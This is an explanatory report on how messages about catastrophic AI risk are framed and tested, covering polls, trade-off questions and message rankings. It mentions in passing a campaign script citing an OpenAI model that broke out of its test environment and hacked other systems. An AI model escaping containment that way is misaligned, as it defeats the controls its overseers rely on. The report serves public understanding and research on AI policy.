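# Testing national-security and other messages about AI catastrophe

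## The messages being compared and the ways of testing them

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of a war or a pandemic, either because people misuse it or because a system escapes human control. People who want governments to act on that risk, and people who want them to hold back, have to describe it to voters and lawmakers. They variously describe it in terms of national security, a race with China, public safety, companies that harm their customers, or human survival. Message testing uses polls, rankings and experiments to study how audiences react to these descriptions. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and groups with a stake in the results paid for much of it.

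Framing is choosing which aspect of an issue to emphasize, and the chosen aspect is the frame. Two speakers can agree on every fact about an AI system and still frame it differently. One might focus on an enemy who could steal it, and the other on the company that sells it.

### Five messages about one danger

Suppose the danger is an AI system that escapes its developer and attacks the computers that run power and water supplies. The example sentences below are not taken from any study.

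- With a national-security message, a speaker presents AI as a threat from enemies, terrorists, thieves or systems out of control, and asks for protection: "A runaway AI system, or one that terrorists steal, could shut off our power and water, so Washington must secure these systems now."
- With a China-competition message, the speaker presents AI as a race the country must win: "If we tie our own companies down with rules, the AI system that can shut off our power and water will belong to Beijing."
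- With a public-safety message, the speaker asks for the controls that apply to other dangerous technologies, such as testing, incident reports and a way to shut the system down: "We test aircraft before they carry passengers, and we should test an AI system that could shut off the water."
- With a consumer-protection message, the speaker talks about harm to users, children, workers or privacy and wants companies held responsible: "If a company's AI system cuts off the power to your home, the company should pay for the damage."
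- With an existential-risk message, the speaker warns of human extinction or a permanent loss of control: "An AI system that can shut off our power and water, and that nobody can switch off, could end up killing us all."

The facts are nearly the same in each sentence, but the culprit and the remedy differ, so a listener who prefers one sentence may be reacting to its culprit or its remedy.

Real messages seldom rely on a single kind of argument. The best-known existential-risk message is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US research and advocacy group, published in May 2023 with the signatures of hundreds of researchers and executives. The statement, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so it relies partly on concerns about public health and defence. Campaign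 scripts combine even more themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that begins with jobs, children and privacy, moves on to an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked others, then raises catastrophe, and ends with a call for rules.

### Security language for and against rules

The security frame needs the most careful handling of the five, because fear of an enemy can lead listeners to opposite conclusions. Someone worried about the theft of AI models, or about terrorists using a chatbot to help make a pathogen, has reason to want tests, guarded laboratories and export controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, used this protective version in a Morning Consult poll of more than 2,000 registered voters. MacKenzie reports in *Voters Concerned About AI National Security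 Risks* that 76% thought it likely that foreign actors would use AI to harm the United States. But those voters could just as well conclude that American companies should build AI faster.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) calls this other conclusion the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country gains security by giving up safety oversight, because speed brings dominance and dominance brings safety. He finds it in speeches and company filings. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing on the AI race, wanted to beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google also appealed to national security when it asked the federal government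 to override state laws on the most advanced models.

Sometimes one speaker uses both versions. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned Congress in 2023 of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, and argued in the same testimony that pausing American development would give power to adversaries. Abiri finds similar rhetoric in Beijing, but cautions that the evidence is more circumstantial because China's policy debates are closed.

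His objection is that the sacrifice pays only if three assumptions hold, and he rejects each of them.

1. The lead must last. Abiri answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.
2. Rules must slow companies down a good deal. Abiri replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and draw investment, though he notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law, which is some distance from AI.
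3. The faster country must end up safer. In his view it ends up with more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons after that, and eventually systems that nobody controls.

The first step is the weak point, because a defender of the race can accept that leads are short and shrinking and still argue that a short lead matters enormously at the right moment. But Abiri's third step shows that the case for rules can be made entirely in terms of security, without appealing to ethics or distrust of business.

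Abiri also claims that equating AI leadership with national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". He supports this with statements from politicians and companies but does not measure how audiences respond to the argument, which message tests can do.

The American press often described AI development as a race well before these speeches. In *Contending Frames*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 US news sources between 2012 and 2020 for four ways of talking about AI. "Competition" meant a race between two or more actors, "Killer Robots" meant weapons that choose and attack targets without supervision, "World Without Work" meant machines that replace human labour, and "Economic Gold Rush" meant vast new wealth. They used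 a keyword search, counting an article as Competition if it mentioned AI within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik" or "rivalry".

Of 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, 3,207 contained at least one of the four frames. Competition appeared 1,702 times, World Without Work 688, Economic Gold Rush 670 and Killer Robots 480. In 2020, Competition appeared 728 times, about as often as the other three combined. Imbrie and colleagues took this as a sign that general news outlets had converged on the Competition frame, which they worried could hinder international cooperation on standards and safety.

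The numbers should be discounted somewhat. More than 95% of the AI articles used none of the four frames, and many were plain financial reporting. The Competition frame also covered rivalry between companies, and the source that used it most, with 380 uses, was PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. Its total is therefore not the number of stories about China. Extinction had no category of its own, and "existential risk" was one of the search terms for Killer Robots.

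The study also stops in 2020, before ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a later analysis of AI news that instead found four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balance of risks, and "effective accelerationism", the view that technology should advance as fast as possible. By then, extinction had become a separate narrative, and the case for speed no longer depended on a foreign rival.

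President Donald Trump supports the race argument as of late 2026. Leaders of the companies that build the most advanced models are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but Trump has resisted one, arguing that China would gain an advantage, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have made the same case against regulation, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

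### What a message is meant to change

Whether a message works depends on what its sender wants from the listener. Concern is the judgement that a danger is likely or serious. Policy support is agreement with a particular rule. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others. A vote is a choice between candidates that depends at least partly on the issue. An action is something that takes time or money, such as signing a petition, writing to a representative or joining a group.

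These results often differ widely. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Conversely, participants in Engagious's first round of sessions backed six proposed rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Advocates of a testing law may therefore be able to win votes without convincing people that AI could end the world.

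Worry does not reliably turn into action either. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), gives a second-hand account of a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults by Social Change Lab, a UK group that studies protest movements. Job loss, which people in many surveys name first among AI harms, scored 58 out of 100 on an index of willingness to act, while environmental harm scored 100.

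Salience matters here because it affects lawmakers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue from political science research that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mostly settle the outcome, even where a majority would like strict rules. They therefore asked respondents which messages would make them most likely to act, rather than which rules they favoured. The answers are still people's predictions about their own behaviour. Signatures on a real petition are better evidence, and votes are better still, but none of the studies in the table below reports effects on votes.

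### How researchers test a message

A poll puts the same questions to a sample of people and uses their answers to estimate what a whole population thinks. The estimate is never exact, since another sample would have given slightly different answers. The margin of error describes the size of that chance variation. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, it is roughly

margin ≈ 0.98 / √*n*

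at the usual 95% level, which means that about 95 of every 100 such samples would land within that distance of the true figure. For 1,007 people the formula gives 3.1 percentage points. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of exactly that size by an advocacy group, states ±4.2, probably because the pollster weighted some respondents more heavily than others to match the electorate, which makes a sample less precise. Its lowest figure for federal oversight, 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models, therefore stands for something between about 55% and 63%.

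The margin of error accounts only for chance, not for a slanted question or an unusual sample. For example, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence in a July 2023 poll, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same wording in a 2024 survey. The surveys were taken in different years, so the gap can't be attributed to the sample alone, but a margin of a few points explains very little of it.

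How pollsters find their respondents also matters. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a probability-based panel, whose members were recruited by random sampling, and reports two waves of about 1,300 adults each. Trippenbach and colleagues recruited 1,063 respondents from five commercial panels, with quotas for different groups. Weighting can make such a sample resemble the country in age, region or past vote, but not necessarily in other respects.

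A plain poll question lets people support several goals at once. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* uses a scale from 0 to 10 for the importance of American leadership, so a respondent can give it a 10 and still want strict rules. A trade-off question makes people choose between two goals. In February 2026, Change Research asked 1,741 registered voters to weigh rules against the risk of falling behind China.

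Other methods compare messages more directly. In a MaxDiff exercise, the method Trippenbach and colleagues used, people repeatedly pick the best and worst of a few messages, which produces a ranking. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script, showing the researcher which lines they react to well or badly. Neither method by itself shows whether a message changed anyone's mind. Engagious rewrote its script between its July and August sessions, replacing warnings from AI executives with the OpenAI hacking case, and the later groups found catastrophe far more plausible. But other lines had changed too, and the news may also have changed, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the new passage.

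A framing experiment deals with that problem by randomly assigning the message each person sees. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, party, mood and everything else, so a difference in their later answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the message. A control group sees no message or a neutral one. If 60% of the control group supports a rule and 66% of those who read a message do, the treatment effect is six points.

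*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an early survey experiment by the group now called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), shows the procedure. Every respondent first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The experiment then randomly assigned each person to read either nothing more or one of three short articles. In one, a national security official called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two said the race raised the risk of catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking. Afterwards everyone rated two policies, more military AI and cooperation with China. Because even the control group had read about an arms race, the experiment measures what each article added to that idea and can't measure the effect of the idea itself. The speakers also differed between articles, so a reader's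 dislike of Musk, for example, might have affected the answers.

Experiments need large groups. The margin of error on the difference between two groups of *m* people each is about 0.98 × √(2/*m*), or nearly ten percentage points for groups of 200 and a little over four for groups of 1,000. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgeted for about 1,600 participants and eight conditions. An even split would put 200 people in each group, enough to detect a large effect on a yes-or-no question but too few to tell which of two decent messages works better.

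Some researchers use the methods in sequence. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) lists interviews, a pilot survey, group discussions and then experimental surveys. This order lets a team drop confusing wording before paying for the experiments.

### Fitting the studies to the five messages

Researchers chose their categories for their own purposes, and few of the categories match the five messages exactly. The table assigns each study's categories to the messages by subject and marks poor fits "loosely".

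| Study | National security | China competition | Public safety | Consumer protection | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues, ranking | Weapons of mass destruction | None | None | Children; jobs; mental health; inequality (loosely) | Existential risk |
| Engagious, dial tests | People using AI to cause catastrophe or gain control over others; chip export controls | None in the outline of the safety script | Government testing; incident reports; "kill switch" | Jobs; harm to kids; privacy | AI by itself as a threat to humans |
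| AI Policy Institute, poll | National-security testing; export controls | Not among the headline items | Mandatory standards; off switch | Worker protections, within rules for data centers | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control |
| GovAI, experiment | Arms race could bring catastrophic war (loosely) | Invest heavily to stay ahead of China | None | None | Hawking on destroying civilization (loosely) |
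| Manifund, planned experiment | AI warfare (loosely) | None named | None named | Job losses; surveillance | Existential risks |
| Imbrie and colleagues, news count | Killer Robots (loosely) | Competition, including rivalry between companies | None | World Without Work | A search term within Killer Robots |

Weapons of mass destruction is the theme closest to national security in the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, since such weapons bring terrorists and hostile states to mind. But it leaves out stolen models and foreign spies, and respondents may read it as simply a safety warning. The ranking has no China theme. GovAI's experiment covers China and war but not children, jobs or product testing.

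No published test appears to put all five messages to the same people. This limits comparisons between the studies, because a message's ranking score depends on the other messages on the list. For example, existential risk came last of the six themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested, but that result doesn't show whether it would also have ranked below a warning about China.

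## Polls on AI risk and on safety versus competition with China

Opinion polls measure what people think before an advocate shows them a message. In 2025 and 2026, Americans told pollsters by wide margins that AI was moving too fast and that people should stay in control of it. Many also wanted the United States to lead in AI. Pollsters have asked in several ways whether caution or American leadership should come first, and the results range from a divided public to four to one in favor of caution.

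### Pace, control and salience

Several pollsters have asked whether AI is developing too fast. In an Associated Press-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in autumn 2026, 64% of adults answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a similar figure for "too fast", 63%, from a February survey. But Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, while 19% called the pace about right and 2% too slow. Among respondents who gave an opinion, 75% told Pew that AI was moving too fast (63 out of 84), compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll. People who would have told Pew they weren't sure probably chose "about right" in the AP-NORC poll, though opinion may instead have softened between February and the autumn.

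Other pollsters found similar figures. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from a firm that tests messages for their effect on support for Democrats, reports that 57% said "too fast" in early 2026. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May.

None of these questions mentions a trade-off or a remedy, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a halt or just time to get used to it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, comes closer by asking adults to choose among four courses for American AI companies. Some 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until it is possible to evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported a preference for slowing over stopping.

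A poll's wording can also make caution very hard to reject. In an Axios Harris poll of 2,123 adults in May 2025, described in AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), 77% wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". Hardly anyone wants a company to get it wrong, so the figure combines support for going slowly with support for doing the work well.

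Support for human control is higher still. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents didn't have to choose between these goals, but the gap of about 30 points between human control and competing with China is hard to explain by the wording of the questions.

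Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67% expected AI to have consequences that people ultimately couldn't control, and that 68% wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety. Government Technology published what seem to be further results from the same poll, in which only 14% disagreed that AI would have uncontrollable consequences. In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it.

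That sentence contains two claims, and a person who accepts the risk but distrusts Congress has no good answer to it. Agree-or-disagree statements also tend to draw agreement, because respondents see no argument on the other side. The same applies to the institute's best-known result, the 86% who wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The pollsters didn't specify a mechanism, and the options the institute discusses range from licences for computing hardware to cutting the power to a data centre, which would cost very different amounts.

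Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. This is directly relevant to choosing between a national-security message about misuse and an existential-risk message about runaway systems, although people can worry more about one danger and still respond better to a message about the other.

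Concern about AI is broad, but most people rank other issues above it. Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. A rank depends on which issues are listed, but this one is consistent with the survey mentioned earlier, in which only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue.

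Fox News polls provide one of the few trends from a single pollster. In December 2025, 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier.

Voters who rank AI near the bottom of a list of issues have probably never weighed safety rules against a lead over China, so they work out an answer while reading the options. In the polls below, wording can therefore change the results considerably.

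### Trade-off questions, poll by poll

The AI Policy Institute ran an early trade-off question for TIME in late June 2024, with 1,040 respondents. They chose between "taking a careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" so that the United States would be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach.

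TIME reported the poll as evidence that voters doubt the case for racing China. But the careful option was also a national-security message, promising protection from terrorists and enemies. Respondents could choose it without accepting that China might get ahead. So the poll is good evidence that voters prefer protective security language to racing language, but weaker evidence that they would give up a lead for safety.

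A second question in the same poll, about what the United States should do with its advantage in AI, produced a much smaller majority. Half of voters wanted the country to use that advantage to prevent anyone from building a powerful system, through safety restrictions and "aggressive testing requirements". Another 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible, outpace China and gain a decisive advantage, and 27% chose neither option. The cautious option required more in this question than in the first, since it meant controlling what other countries build.

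In March 2025, the polling firm Change Research asked voters to choose between two approaches to AI, each with a stated drawback. Its *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 62% favoured "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", while only 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that meant more risk from AI. This is a fairer test than the poll for TIME, though "safe and fair" credits the rules with two benefits, and innovation is not the same thing as a lead over China.

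Change Research named China in its next poll, which surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that might give China the lead in AI. The firm did not publish the split, so the margin could be narrow or wide. Two months earlier, in a separate survey of 1,741 people, 70% expected AI to change their lives.

Fox News's pollsters interviewed 1,001 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, on 12–15 December 2025. Eight in 10 favoured a careful approach to developing AI to manage potential risks to the United States, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question didn't mention a drawback to either option, so a respondent could choose the careful approach and assume that America would stay ahead anyway.

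When the pollsters asked voters in the same survey who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation at all. Many of the voters who wanted a careful approach would therefore have opposed any particular law to enforce it.

Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people on 11 March 2026 which of two priorities mattered more for the government. Of those, 58% chose giving new jobs and benefits such as health care to workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited what technology companies could earn. 20% chose incentives for companies so that "America outcompetes the rest of the world", even if the companies profited while eliminating American jobs. The remaining 22% weren't sure.

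Both options have a downside here too, but one falls on technology companies and the other on workers. In the same survey, 55% thought technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI, so for many respondents helping workers had no downside. The question also tests a consumer-protection message against a competition message with an unpopular beneficiary, and has nothing to do with catastrophe.

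*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported in March on a poll paid for by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups whose members' work AI threatens. Guardrails and copyright protection both had more support than the idea that it is important for America to lead China in technology. Respondents rated each one separately, so they could support all three without choosing between them. The coalition called the matter "a vote-moving issue", but such ratings cannot show whether it changes votes.

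In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The question mentioned a drawback of requiring the standards but none of going without them, and it did not mention China.

Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. This is the main counterexample to the claim that voters will pick safety whenever they have to choose.

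The table lists the questions with full figures and adds one from the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, which asked people to choose between a focus on reviewing AI for safety and a focus on AI's opportunities. The last column shows the share favoring caution among people who chose a side. It is *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of all respondents for caution and *b* the share for speed or leadership.

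| Question | Caution | Speed or leadership | Neither | Caution among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024, use of the US advantage | 50% | 23% | 27% | 68% |
| Change Research, March 2025, rules or innovation | 62% | 20% | 18% | 76% |
| Fox News, December 2025, careful or rapid | 80% | 20% | Almost none | 80% |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026, workers or outcompeting the world | 58% | 20% | 22% | 74% |
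| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, safety review or opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% | 78% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, standards even if slower | 86% | 9% | 5% | 91% |

The share of respondents favoring caution ranges from 50% to 86%, but on four of the six questions it is between 74% and 80% when undecided respondents are excluded. Some of the apparent disagreement between pollsters therefore comes from how easily respondents could avoid choosing. Excluding them assumes that undecided people would divide like everyone else, but they might be less worried about AI than the people who answered.

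The AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution and Blue Rose works on messages that help Democrats. Fox News and Quinnipiac found majorities at least as large as theirs, so the pollsters' interests don't explain the pattern.

### Why voters can want both safety and the lead

Supporters of the race argument can also cite polling. RAND surveyed 2,000 Americans in spring 2025 and found that 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, including 37% who gave it a ten. The same share, 72%, rated their concern at six or more if China became the leader. RAND's answer to whether the public agreed with the White House that AI is a contest America must win was "a resounding yes".

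Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June, 43% of 3,488 adults called US leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important and 22% not too or not at all important. Most of the difference from RAND's 72% comes from what each organization counts as support. If Pew's "somewhat important" answers are included, its figure rises from 43% to 77%. Roughly three quarters of Americans lean towards wanting the US to lead, but fewer than half feel strongly about it.

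Neither organization asked for a trade-off, so their figures are compatible with every result in the table. Change Research's March 2025 survey shows this directly, because the same 2,299 voters answered both kinds of question. Of these, 62% wanted strict rules even if they slowed innovation, and 65% thought it worthwhile to try to keep the American lead over China. At least 27% of voters (62 + 65 − 100) must therefore have held both views, and the true share is probably higher.

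There's nothing confused about that. A voter who wants both goals will choose caution when

*w*ₛ × Δ*s* > *w*ₗ × Δ*l*

Here *w*ₛ and *w*ₗ are how much the voter cares about safety and about the lead, Δ*s* is how much safety the cautious option seems to add, and Δ*l* is how much of the lead it seems to give up. Ratings like RAND's measure *w*ₗ. Trade-off questions measure the result of the whole comparison, and their wording influences Δ*s* and Δ*l*. If the loss of the lead seems small or unlikely, even voters who care most about the lead can choose safety.

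Voters also disagree about which country leads in AI. Pew found that 36% believed China was more advanced, 12% the United States, and 18% neither, while 33% weren't sure. Warnings about losing the lead therefore rest on a premise that only about one American in eight accepts. Someone who thinks China is already ahead might hear "we could fall behind" as old news or as a reason to hurry, and the pollsters can't tell which.

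RAND's data also raise doubts about what people mean by "leadership". Respondents who were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, after RAND adjusted for sex, education and age, but they were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND took this to mean that many Americans want leadership because they value the technology's opportunities, while worry about China reflects a general view of China. A message about competition with China relies on both attitudes, which are held partly by different people.

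Some respondents may see no trade-off because, like Gilad Abiri in the previous section, they dispute that rules slow companies down much. They still have to pick an option, and will most likely pick the rules. Their answers add to the majority for safety without showing that they would accept falling behind.

### How wording moves the split

The first influence is the adjective. The Fox News and TIME questions use "careful", a favorable word whose opposite is "careless", while "rapid" is at least neutral. Change Research used "strict", which is less favorable to the cautious side, and 62% still chose that option, so the adjective can't account for the whole majority.

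The polls also attached different benefits to caution. Fox News's pollsters linked it to managing risks "to the U.S.", and TIME's poll linked it to stopping terrorists, which gives patriotic respondents a reason to be cautious. In Blue Rose's question, caution came with a promise of jobs and health care. Although the percentages were similar, respondents were agreeing to different things.

The tradeoff a question describes probably has the largest effect on answers, but the evidence is mixed. Quinnipiac's respondents accepted slower development by 86% to 9%, while Politico's were divided when told that slowing down could also mean falling behind China. Timing probably doesn't explain the difference, since the polls were weeks apart, but the mention of China may not fully explain it either. Change Research also told voters that China might take the lead, and a majority still wanted stricter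 rules.

The results may differ because of where each question placed the loss of the lead. Change Research asked voters to choose rules, with a lost lead as a possible side effect. Politico asked voters whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, which made the loss central. The polls also had different samples and answer options, and there were five months of news between them. Only an experiment that randomly assigned the two wordings to halves of one sample could show whether the wording explains the difference.

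No pollster in this group told respondents how far the country would fall behind China or how much the risk of disaster would be reduced, so respondents had to imagine both. Falling behind by a month is very different from falling behind for good, and a small reduction in risk is very different from a large one. A politician who cites the results as support for a particular law is assuming that voters imagined the same amounts as the politician did.

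Support for a policy can change with the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute tested this by pairing an identically worded ban on local data centres with two alternatives. When the alternative was to allow data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose the data centres. When the alternative was to allow data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency standards, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the data centres.

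The institute found a similar pattern for advanced AI as a whole. Voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. But they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Support for a ban was therefore 63% or 21% depending on the alternative, so advocates and opponents could each cite an accurate figure that suits them. The institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of no regulation more than a call for prohibition, and the other two results support that.

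The standards questions have a weakness too. The institute says it paired most options with their strongest objection, but its report describes the option without regulation as making users solely responsible for illegal activity. Few opponents of mandatory standards argue for that. Cruz, Sacks and the AI companies argue that rules would let China win, and the 78% to 8% result doesn't show how mandatory standards would fare against that argument.

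### Questions about extinction

Polls on whether AI could destroy humanity vary even more than the trade-off polls. Three appeared within about a month in autumn 2026. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the Politico poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But in an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. More respondents in that poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%) or of many lost jobs (65%).

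The three results can all be true of the same public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 people, 33 think extinction is more likely than not, 30 think it has a one-in-ten chance, and 37 think it is practically impossible. If a pollster asks whether the risk is high, 33 people would say yes, but if the question is whether extinction is a real possibility, 63 would, because the middle group would also say yes.

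*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* uses for comparison a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 5%. A researcher who gave that estimate could honestly say yes to a "real possibility" and no to a "high risk". A person can also be "concerned" about a small chance of something terrible. Only 38 points of Quinnipiac's 73% came from people who said they were very concerned.

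For the same reason, older polls make a poor baseline. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports that 61% believed in May of that year that AI could threaten civilization. In the later poll in Government Technology, 58% feared that AI "could risk the future of humankind". The three-point difference is very weak evidence of whether opinion moved, because the threat and the verb both changed between the two questions.

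### One sentence, four results

Agreement varied widely even when several pollsters used exactly the same words from the Center for AI Safety's statement, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Rethink Priorities, a research group, found 59% agreement in a national survey, compared with the 70% of voters and roughly 40% of Harvard undergraduates mentioned earlier. At a Harvard talk in March 2026 promoting a book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone, 93% of the audience members who completed both surveys agreed before the talk began.

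Neither Harvard figure represents the country. One comes from the university's undergraduates, and the other from an audience, mostly from outside Harvard, who had chosen to spend an evening on a book about extinction. The gap between 59% and 70% is more interesting because both surveys were meant to describe the American population, although one sampled the general public and the other voters.

The answer options could explain the gap. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed in the group's original survey, which leaves 15% who did neither. In a follow-up survey, people could also say that they neither agreed nor disagreed, or that they didn't know. Excluding the 15% would raise agreement in the original survey to 59 / 85 = 69%, close to the voters' 70%. The match may be a coincidence, but removing or hiding a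 middle option can plausibly produce a gap of this size with no difference in opinion.

Surrounding questions can also affect answers. At the Harvard talk, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and then said how confident they were, before judging the statement. They had just been thinking about human extinction, unlike a respondent who reaches the statement after questions on hospital costs. Answers could also depend on whether respondents know who signed the statement or who is paying for the poll.

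Poll results can also change over time, even when the same organization runs the surveys. In its follow-up, Rethink Priorities found 31.2% disagreeing, up from 26%. The new sample was smaller than those of many national polls, so chance may explain some of the increase.

The follow-up is also the best evidence on what people mean when they reject the sentence, because Rethink Priorities asked them to explain. Its researchers sorted the explanations of those who disagreed into themes. The most common, in 36% of these answers, was that other priorities were more important, often climate change. In 23.4%, people said AI would not cause extinction, and in 21.6%, that it was not yet a threat. Smaller groups said humans would keep control (8.8%) or mentioned AI's benefits (8.8%), and 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

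These are shares of the 31.2% who disagreed. About 11% of the full sample (0.36 × 31.2) disagreed and mentioned other priorities, and about 7% (0.234 × 31.2) disagreed and simply denied that AI would cause extinction. Outright disbelief was therefore less common than disagreement, though some of those who trusted in human control presumably also doubted that AI would cause extinction.

Many objections were to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One respondent found it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and others thought AI worth monitoring but not in the same class as a pandemic. People who accept that AI is dangerous can still reject the statement because it also ranks AI alongside other disasters. Rethink Priorities noted that such people might still support action on AI risk. It also warned that comparisons with other threats might provoke a backlash, but acknowledged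 that its data didn't show this happening.

Among younger people who disagreed, 43.3% explained that other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8% of older people who disagreed. This might help explain the Harvard undergraduates' low agreement, since students who put climate change first could disagree without thinking AI is harmless.

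## Ranking messages against one another

Many people who rejected the Center for AI Safety's sentence said that other problems mattered more than AI. A ranking measures such priorities by asking each person to choose between messages. The main published ranking of AI messages is the October 2025 study by Trippenbach and colleagues, a joint project of the Seismic Foundation (which researches public attitudes to AI), the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The researchers concluded that advocates should talk about jobs and children, and that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public".

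### From choices to scores

The researchers wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages similar in length so that none would be picked just for being shorter. On 20 and 21 October, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling.

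If a respondent sees messages A, B, C and D and picks A as best and D as worst, we know that A beats the other three and that B and C both beat D. Only the order of B and C is unknown, so two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons.

The survey produced 1,063 × 15 = 15,945 of these sets of four. That makes 63,780 message appearances, or about 3,540 for each of the 18 messages. The average respondent saw each message a little more than three times.

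The simplest way to score a message is

score = (*B* − *W*) / *N*

where *B* is the number of times people picked it as best, *W* the number of times they picked it as worst, and *N* the number of times it appeared. A score of +1 would mean that it won every time, and −1 that it lost every time. The counts below are invented.

| Message | Appearances | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
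| A | 3,540 | 1,310 | 530 | +0.22 |
| B | 3,540 | 880 | 870 | 0.00 |
| C | 3,540 | 640 | 1,350 | −0.20 |

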